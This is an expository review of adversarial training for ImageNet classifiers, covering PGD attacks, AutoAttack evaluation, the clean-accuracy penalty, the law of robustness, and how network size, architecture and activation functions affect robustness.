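# Scaling Model Size, Architecture and Compute in Adversarial Training of ImageNet Classifiers

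## Adversarial training on ImageNet and how its accuracy cost is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep the same prediction when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to an image's pixels. At every training step, an algorithm alters the images within a fixed limit to increase the network's error, and the network learns from the altered versions. A network trained this way usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than the same network trained normally. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks, newer designs, longer training or more data can reduce this loss of accuracy, and by how much.

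Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-1k, usually called ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers have used to compare image classifiers since the early 2010s. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Robustness researchers use the validation images as their test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the network's top answer is correct. Experiments that need less compute use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224.

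### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a network's error, could make the network misclassify it. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method, which computes how the error changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, a shift about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classify the panda as a gibbon.

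They explain that such small changes are enough because the effects add up across many inputs. If a unit adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by ε*mn*. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its contributions mostly cancel.

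### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and θ denotes the network's weights. The perturbation δ lists the change to each colour value in the image. Its l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest change, and the radius ε is the limit on that size. *L* is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on each image. 𝔼 is the average of these losses,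 taken in practice over the training set, and the outer minimum is the lowest average achievable by changing the weights.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where *x*ᵗ is the altered image after *t* steps, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the radius is 4 and the step size 3. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the value to 103. A second positive step would take it to 106, and the projection returns it to 104.

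Using several attack steps matters because a one-step attack is too easy to defend against. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an early example of adversarial training on ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network against one-step attacks. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, the network classified 74.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack but 7.5% under an attack that repeated the step.

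### The threat model, AutoAttack and RobustBench

A threat model defines which changes an attacker may make. The usual one on ImageNet is l-infinity with radius 4/255, which lets an attacker who knows the whole network change each colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, describe this radius as the standard, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses it. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

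Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly it should count only images that no allowed change can break, but computing that is intractable. A real attack gives an upper bound, since an image that survives a clumsy attack may fall to a better one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make that bound tighter and to take the tuning out of researchers' hands. It runs four attacks:

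- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by a difference among the top scores. Cross-entropy gradients can round to zero when a network is very confident; the division removes that escape.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
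- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The resulting accuracy can differ enough from the reported figure to change how models rank. For 13 of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found a robust accuracy more than ten points lower than reported. For the one ImageNet model in the set with radius 4/255, the figure fell from 33.4% to 27.6%.

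*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the common test on a public leaderboard. Running it on all 50,000 validation images would take too long, so the leaderboard tests every ImageNet model on the same 5,000, drawn at random. The attack's own randomness hardly matters, since a small network's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.01 percentage points over four runs. The choice of images matters more, giving a standard error of about 0.6 points for an accuracy near 75%. That error is tolerable when comparing two robust models on the same sample, but less so when one accuracy comes from all 50,000 images, as published figures for normally trained networks usually do.

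Croce and colleagues also caution that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness in general but not sufficient.

### The clean-accuracy penalty

The cost of adversarial training is a difference between two networks. Call the normally trained network of the same architecture the standard twin. Then

clean-accuracy penalty = clean accuracy of the standard twin − clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network,

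in percentage points. Robust accuracy does not enter the formula. The threat model does, because a wider radius costs more: when Singh and colleagues retrained one of their largest networks from 4/255 to 8/255, its clean accuracy dropped by about four points, to 71.7%. Penalties at different radii therefore do not belong in one comparison.

Robustness papers rarely report the twin's accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) attributes this mostly to habit, since researchers compare new robust models with earlier robust ones. He made the missing comparison for the RobustBench models and found an average accuracy loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet. He writes the difference with the opposite sign.

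The definition leaves open how to train the twin. For many ImageNet networks, Bunzel used the original published recipe rather than later, improved ones. A better recipe raises the twin's accuracy, and therefore the penalty, even though the robust network is unchanged. If only the robust network is trained on a long modern schedule, the penalty looks smaller than it is.

Three claims about scale are easily confused: as robust networks grow, clean accuracy rises, robust accuracy rises, and the penalty shrinks. In the invented figures below, all in per cent except the last column, the first two claims hold but the third does not.

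| Network | Standard twin, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, robust | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 76 | 66 | 36 | 10 |
| Large | 84 | 74 | 50 | 10 |

The larger robust network gains 8 points of clean accuracy and 14 of robust accuracy, but the penalty for adversarial training is unchanged because the network's standard-trained twin also gains 8 points of clean accuracy. If the large twin had reached 86%, the penalty would have grown to 12 points. The two middle columns, which list the robust network's clean and robust accuracy, would be the same in either case, so they can't show whether the penalty changed. The difference between those two columns doesn't measure the penalty either, since it narrows here from 30 points to 24 while the penalty stays the same.

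### What the attack steps cost

Comparisons of scale also need a fair count of compute, and the number of epochs (passes through the training set) understates how much adversarial training uses. Each PGD step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which takes one full forward pass and one full backward pass through the network. After *K* such steps, the weight update needs one more of each. An iteration therefore takes *K* + 1 times the compute of a normal one, and *E* epochs with *K* steps take about as much as *E*(*K* + 1) normal epochs, according to *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020).

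Singh and colleagues use this measure to compare schedules. Fifty epochs with two attack steps take as much compute as 150 normal epochs (50 × 3), as do 75 epochs with one step (75 × 2) and 37.5 epochs with three (37.5 × 4). A 100-epoch run with one step takes more compute than the 50-epoch run with two, because it is equivalent to 200 normal epochs. Recent work has used even more compute. Three of the four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained for 300 epochs with three steps, equivalent to 1,200 normal epochs.

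*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step adversarial training of one network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single graphics card. To reduce this time, the paper proposes taking the pixel gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. The network trains on each batch of images several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and the number of epochs is divided by the number of repeats, which keeps the total compute close to that of normal training. The ImageNet recipes that Singh and colleagues compare still use one to three separate attack steps.

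### Three families of networks

Most robust ImageNet models belong to one of three families or use elements from them. The families differ partly in the stem, the first layers, which turn pixels into features for later blocks.

ResNet, the oldest of the three, is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each block adds its result to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The resolution falls in stages from the first layers to the output. ResNet-50, a common version, has 25 million weights.

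ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that takes some of its design from transformers but uses convolutions throughout. Its standard stem cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. ConvNeXt-T, the smallest version commonly used for adversarial training, has 28.6 million weights.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into larger patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its blocks use attention, which updates each token using all the others. The number of tokens stays the same in every block. ViT-S has 22.1 million weights.

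These three versions also need similar compute, between 4.1 and 4.6 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image, which makes them well suited to comparisons of design. The larger ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B each have close to 90 million weights.

### Four views of what scaling can do

Mądry and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to networks that are too small to handle both unaltered and adversarial images, and propose larger networks as the remedy. A robust network must give the same answer for every image in a box around each photograph. They argue that this makes the boundary between classes much more complicated, so the network needs significantly more capacity than it would for unaltered images alone. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen a hint of this effect on ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points in a deeper network and 0.8 points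 in the original, though both were trained to resist only one-step attacks.

Singh and colleagues found that small changes to the training scheme and the architecture, especially a stem made of several convolutions, significantly affected robustness. Their best ConvNeXt-T reached 50.2% robust accuracy, beating an earlier network with 3.6 times as many weights. If they are right, some of the robustness that seems to require a larger model can come from better design choices at the same size.

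Others think the data must grow along with the network. Croce and colleagues observed that extra training images eased the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among CIFAR-10 models. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also links this trade-off to insufficient data. The ImageNet leaderboard can hardly be used to test the idea, since Bunzel counts 29 of 30 models as using no additional data.

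The least hopeful view, that scaling runs into a limit, comes from researchers who fit scaling laws to many adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10. These laws are formulas that predict performance from model size, data or compute, and they can approach a plateau that no further increase in scale would exceed. An older theoretical argument, which Bunzel credits to Tsipras and colleagues, holds that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is inherent and not a product of poor training. The two claims are separate, because robust accuracy could level off while the penalty in clean accuracy kept shrinking, or keep rising while the penalty stayed the same.

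## The case for larger networks: depth, width and image resolution

If robust classification needs more capacity, some networks should be large enough to classify unaltered images well but too small to do so under attack. Mądry and colleagues found such networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn to classify accurately under normal training assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. A network unable to draw a complicated boundary can limit its worst-case loss this way, because an attacker cannot change its answer. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial images fell.

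ImageNet networks of the usual sizes don't collapse like this, so the question for them is how much more robust they become as they grow. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of one network, Inception v3, by factors from 0.5 to 2. They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Among normally trained networks, a medium-sized one had the best ratio. Among adversarially trained networks, the ratio for one-step attacks rose with width and came close to 1 at double width. The ratio for attacks with repeated steps also mostly rose, but no network's ratio came near 1. They found no benefit from training on repeated-step attacks and suggested that resisting so many possible changes to an image might take much larger models.

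### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave the capacity argument a mathematical form. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that produces it. If this constant is small, a small change to the pixels cannot move the output far. They proved that, with high probability over the training data,

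$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2 \le \sigma^2-\tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\ge\,\tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here *f* is the function the network computes, *p* is its number of parameters, *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of values in each input. The noise level σ² is the variance that remains in the labels once the input is known, and τ is how far the training error falls below σ². Ω̃ means "at least of this order", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

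If a network has as many parameters as there are training examples, the square root equals √*d*, which is about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and any close fit to the data must be steep. With *nd* parameters, the square root falls to 1, and the theorem no longer rules out a smooth fit. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about *d* times as many parameters as merely fitting it.

The proof uses a counting argument with random labels, either +1 or −1. In high dimensions, for the kinds of data the theorem covers, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't often produce both labels. The rarer label has a probability of at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²), so the probability of matching *n* independent examples is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinguishable functions,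 so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(*p* − *nd*/*L*²). That chance is negligible unless *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², or equivalently, *L* is at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

Isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, is the most demanding of the theorem's three assumptions. Gaussian data have it, as do points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Bubeck and Sellke believe the assumption is realistic for data lying on a lower-dimensional surface, as photographs plausibly do, but the result they cite covers only surfaces with a particular kind of curvature. The other two assumptions are that the network's output varies smoothly with parameters of reasonable size and that the labels contain some noise. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit the labels perfectly.

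About *nd* parameters are also enough to fit the data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a function that has a small bump of the right height at each training input and is zero everywhere else. The law concerns the fit to training data, not test accuracy, and this function would be useless on new images.

### What the law implies for ImageNet

In a passage they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, using 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. They assumed that the images' effective dimension, the number of directions in which they really vary, is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000. Under that assumption, the law requires at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks researchers were training robustly on ImageNet had between 100 million and a billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not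 exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of training images and the effective dimension of the data. It uses 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, but ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training images. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. The table multiplies images by dimensions for each combination, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

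| Training images | Effective dimension 2,000 | Effective dimension 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million (full ImageNet) | 28 billion parameters | 560 million |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet-1k) | 2.6 billion | 51 million |

The largest parameter estimate is more than 500 times the smallest, which is below the size of ConvNeXt-B. Bubeck and Sellke have a reason to distrust a dimension as low as 40, since data confined to a small region behave in the theorem as if they had more dimensions. But they accept a similar published estimate for MNIST, slightly above ten, as consistent with their calculation. Under the law, MNIST requires one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law's estimate is fairly close for such a rough calculation, and much closer than the older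 rule of one parameter per training example.

Better numbers would not settle whether Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to ImageNet classifiers, because the theorem measures changes to an image by their Euclidean length, while the usual ImageNet attack limits the largest change to any one pixel value. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit their training labels with error below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid its conclusion.

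Later theory shows how much the estimate depends on isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, by Peter (2026), reviews what happens without it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved a version for any data in a bounded region, but the bound is only of order √(*n*/*p*), without the factor *d*. For ImageNet-1k, this weaker law requires little more than a million parameters, and all the networks compared here have many times that number.

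Peter keeps the factor *d* under weaker assumptions. One of his theorems allows smooth functions to stray from their average more often than they do on Gaussian data. It holds only while the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is below 61 times the number of training examples. That factor is at least 3.8, so on ImageNet-1k the theorem covers at most about 20 million parameters, fewer than ResNet-50 has. Peter shows that some cap of this kind is unavoidable. His other theorems, for networks with many outputs and for mixtures of different kinds of data, have no such cap, but they still assume isoperimetry.

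Size may also not be enough to make a network robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, which stay non-robust however many parameters they have. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that robust networks must be large, but it gives no reliable figure for ImageNet. It also doesn't guarantee that enlarging a given network will help, so evidence for that has to come from training runs.

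### Depth: from 152 to 638 layers

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, added blocks to a ResNet until it had 638 layers. They trained each network only on adversarial images for 110 epochs, with 30 attack steps per update. Including the attack steps, this equals 3,410 normal epochs. The perturbation radius was 16/255, and the test attack was PGD with 2,000 steps.

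Measuring robustness reliably required many attack steps. A ResNet-152 trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images classified 56.2% of images correctly against 10 steps of PGD, but only 20.9% against 2,000. The accuracy of the network trained on adversarial images alone fell from 52.5% to 39.2%, with almost all of the decline in the first 500 steps.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust gain over ResNet-152 (points) |
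|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1 | 42.2 | – |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5 | 43.8 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4 | 44.6 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 4.5 |

Robust accuracy rises by a little over two points for each doubling of depth, at about the same rate from 152 to 338 layers as from 338 to 638. The smaller steps in the table are less certain than this trend, because halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 images raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 1.1 points, twice the difference between 518 and 638 layers. (For ResNet-638, Xie and Yuille's text also gives a clean accuracy of 68.7%, which fits the sequence of clean accuracies less well.)

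As expected from the capacity argument, extra depth helped normally trained networks far less than adversarially trained ones. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised the clean accuracy of normally trained networks by 0.5 points, from 78.9%, and Xie and Yuille found that the improvement had become marginal after 200 layers. Over the same range, adversarially trained networks gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy. The clean-accuracy penalty of adversarial training therefore shrank from 16.8 points at 152 layers to 14.0 at 338.

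Xie and Yuille concluded that a network of 152 layers is still shallow for adversarial training, but their experiments with batch normalisation complicate that conclusion. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages taken over many images, and these averages differ between clean and adversarial images. When Xie and Yuille took an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and readjusted only its normalisation layers on clean images, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. This recovered nearly two-thirds of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training without adding layers, so the filters had already learned much of what clean images require. The experiment doesn't show that one network can be this accurate on clean images and remain as accurate on adversarial ones, because the readjustment suits the network to clean images only.

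Another change to normalisation raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 3.0 points, more than adding 186 layers did, and required no extra compute. A network normally uses averages from the current batch during training and averages accumulated over the whole run at test time. The change was to use the accumulated averages for the last ten epochs of training as well.

These accuracies can't be compared with results at radius 4/255. At 16/255 an attacker can change each colour value four times as far, which makes the attack harder to resist. But Xie and Yuille's attacker had to make the network predict one particular wrong class, chosen at random from the other 999, whereas the usual test counts any wrong answer. This makes the attack easier to resist, because it is much harder to make a network mistake a dog for a teapot than to make it confuse two similar breeds. The results don't show the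 size of either effect. Only the trend with depth carries over to the smaller radius, and its slope may differ there.

### Depth, width and resolution together

The 2020 evidence at radius 4/255 comes from smooth adversarial training, which replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, with a smooth approximation. That change alone raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3%. The larger networks below all include it, so their gains are in addition to this one.

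| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-200 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 42.3 |
| ResNet enlarged in depth, width and resolution | 78.2 | 51.2 |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 82.2 | 58.6 |

Compound scaling, which increases depth, width and image resolution together, raised the ResNet's clean accuracy by 8.5 points and its robust accuracy by 8.9. EfficientNets are designed to grow in this way, from the small B0 upwards, and L1 is among the largest. An adversarially trained L1 has higher clean accuracy than the normally trained ResNet-152 in Xie and Yuille's experiments. This is perhaps the best single result for the view that larger networks remedy the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. However, it doesn't measure that loss, because the two architectures differ and a normally trained EfficientNet-L1 is also far more accurate than a ResNet-152.

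The robust accuracies in this table are probably somewhat too high because they come from a single attack, PGD with 200 steps, rather than from AutoAttack. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the level of robustness.

Theory gives more reason to doubt the benefit of higher resolution than that of greater depth or width. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of values that an attacker can change. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small effects add up therefore implies that larger images should be harder to defend. But larger images also contain detail that helps to tell classes apart, and a convolutional network does more computation on them with the same weights. The enlarged ResNet took larger images and was still more robust than ResNet-50, so any harm from resolution was smaller than the combined benefits of the enlargement.

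*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that higher resolution inside the network also helps. The first layers of ResNet-50 halve the image's height and width twice before the main blocks begin. Peng and colleagues moved the second halving into the first group of blocks, so part of the network worked at a higher resolution. Robust accuracy at 4/255, measured with ten-step PGD, rose from 30.4% to 33.1%, and clean accuracy rose by one point. They kept the number of parameters close to ResNet-50's throughout, so parameter count doesn't explain the gain, though the higher resolution takes more computation.

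Larger networks also do better when training uses much less compute. *Robust Principles* (2023) used fast adversarial training, which takes one attack step per update and runs for only a few epochs. EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, reached 48.8% clean accuracy and 26.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. EfficientNet-B5, with 30 million, reached 55.9% and 33.3%. ResNeXt-50, from another family, has 25 million parameters and almost matched B5's results, at 57.3% and 33.1%, so size mattered more than network family in this comparison.

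### Width and perturbation stability

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that perturbation stability gets worse as networks get wider, although the results so far suggest that enlarging a network improves everything. The paper introduced this measure, which is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct. Robust accuracy also requires the network to classify the image correctly.

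They studied training objectives of the form

$$\text{loss on clean images} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{increase in loss that an attack can cause}$$

With λ = 1, the two terms add up to the loss on adversarial images, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. Most of the experiments used TRADES, which replaces the second term with a measure of how much the attack changes the prediction. The networks were WideResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) at 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, first with the usual λ of 6 and then with the λ that gave the best robust accuracy at each width.

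| Width | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbation stability (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At λ = 6, stability falls as the network widens. From width 5 to width 10, this drop cancels the small gain in clean accuracy, so robust accuracy stops rising. When λ is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. Someone who tuned λ on a small network and reused it on larger ones would therefore wrongly conclude that width had stopped helping.

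In the tuned rows, all three networks do best at a stability of about 72%. The widest network's robustness and clean accuracy are both 8.4 points higher than the narrowest's. Extra width helped by letting the network classify more images correctly at the same stability, as one would expect from the capacity argument.

However, increasing the weight λ from 6 to 18 lowered the widest network's clean accuracy by 2.7 points while raising its robust accuracy by 2.2 points. The tradeoff was better with the original objective, where doubling λ from 1 to 2 raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

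Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theorem about how steeply the loss can change near an image. For very wide networks that stay close to their starting weights, they show that the gradient with respect to the input is at most of order √(*mH*), where *m* is the width and *H* the depth. This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's result that a larger network can be smoother. Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower limit on steepness for networks that fit their data, which falls as parameters are added, while Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit that rises with width. Both limits can hold because a wide network can be either smoother or steeper than a narrow one, depending partly on the training objective. Since an upper limit doesn't prove that wide networks actually are steeper, Wu and colleagues also estimated steepness during training on CIFAR-10 and found that it generally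 increased with width.

Width Adjusted Regularization avoids a separate search for λ at every width. It first tunes λ on a thin network and records the ratio between the two loss terms at the end of training. While a wider network trains, the algorithm keeps adjusting λ to hold the ratio near that value. For the widest network, it settled on a λ of 16.4 and reached 56.5% robust accuracy, the same as a full manual search, in 50 GPU hours instead of 192. The improvement also appeared under AutoAttack, where the same architecture reached 54.7%, up from 53.1% with ordinary TRADES. With extra unlabelled images, doubling the width of a slightly shallower network raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8%.

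Wu and colleagues worked only with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it is an open question whether large ImageNet networks need a larger λ. Xie and Yuille trained only on adversarial images at every depth, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the CIFAR-10 finding carries over to ImageNet and holds for depth as well as width, Xie and Yuille's deepest networks could have been more robust with more weight on stability, and the gains in their table understate how much depth can improve robustness.

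### Separating size from design

Making a network deeper or wider changes its proportions as well as its size, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, a gain in robustness may come from either. To separate the two, they trained more than 150 models on ImageNet and held the number of parameters near 26 million while they compared designs. At that size, a deeper and narrower network was 2.6 points more robust than ResNet-50 at 4/255, so some of the benefit of depth comes from proportions. When they made the networks deeper and narrower still, however, the low-compute one-step training became unstable and robustness collapsed.

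Parameter count can be a poor guide to robustness when comparing different architectures. The smallest RobArch network was more robust under AutoAttack than WideResNet50-2, which has 2.6 times as many parameters. Within the RobArch family, however, robust accuracy rose with size.

Better design and training now let small networks reach robust accuracies similar to those of 2019 and 2020, so those earlier results are a poor guide to how large a network has to be today. The compound-scaled ResNet of 2020 was only one point more robust than Singh and colleagues' small ConvNeXt-T of 2023, even though it was measured with the weaker PGD test. The best results still come from very large networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, a record at the time, for a model with one billion parameters. That parameter count is a tenth of the lowest figure in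 Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet. The model also learned from about a billion images, however, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

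## The case for better design: activation functions and the proportions of residual networks

Changing ResNet-50's activation function has raised its robust accuracy more than tripling its depth did. Each unit applies this function to the weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result. ResNets normally use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero.

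Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, conjectured that the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero harms adversarial training by weakening the adversarial images the network learns from and by worsening its weight updates. A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes. If an attack step moves a unit's input from just below zero to just above it, the gradient computed before the step gave that unit no influence, although it now has full influence. In normal training this problem arises only when the weights are updated, but in adversarial training it also arises during the search for the altered image.

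One smooth replacement is parametric softplus, shown here with its slope:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

A larger α brings the curve closer to ReLU. At α = 10, the value used in the experiments, the slope is 0.38 at an input of −0.05 and 0.62 at 0.05, while ReLU's slope is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second. Another replacement for ReLU is SiLU, *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero.

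### Smoother gradients for the attack and the update

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs using a one-step attack of radius 4/255, and tested it against 200-step PGD. To isolate the effect of the gradient, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of softplus only in the backward pass. The attack and the weight update have separate backward passes, so they could change each one separately.

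| Smooth function used in | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReLU throughout) | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Gradients for the weight update | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Gradients for both | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| The whole network (SiLU) | 69.7 | 42.3 |

Smoothing the gradients used to compute the attack raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, as harder training images usually do. The attack was stronger with smooth gradients, and a single step cut the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 to 12.9%, compared with 16.9% using ReLU's own gradients. Smoothing the gradients used to update the weights improved both accuracies and lowered the training loss. In normal training, the same change raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

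Extra training did not make up for ReLU's poor gradients. A second attack step raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

Better gradients alone account for 3.9 of the 9.3 points that SiLU gained. Using softplus in the forward pass as well brought robust accuracy to 38.7%, 3.6 points short of SiLU. Softplus and SiLU are both smooth, so smoothness can't explain that difference. A smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs reached 40.3%, so SiLU's response to negative inputs is not the main reason for its gain either.

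The best evidence that smoothness matters comes from ELU, a function with an adjustable slope just below zero. When that slope matches the slope above zero, ELU is smooth, and ResNet-50 reached 41.1% robust accuracy. When the slope below zero was twice as steep, robust accuracy fell to 33.2%, about the same as with ReLU. A variant of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost at most half a point over the same range.

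### A new activation against three times the depth

Xie and colleagues also enlarged the ReLU network, which allows a direct comparison of design with size. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | ReLU | SiLU | Gain from SiLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4 | 46.0 | 6.6 |
| ResNet enlarged in depth, width and resolution | 46.3 | 51.2 | 4.9 |

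ResNet-50 with SiLU was 2.9 points more robust than a ReLU network three times as deep, but the ReLU network enlarged in all three ways beat ResNet-50 with SiLU by 4 points. The gains from SiLU and from size partly overlap, since tripling the depth added 6.4 points with ReLU but 3.7 with SiLU. SiLU's advantage roughly halved between the smallest and the largest network, though three networks are too few to tell whether it would keep shrinking.

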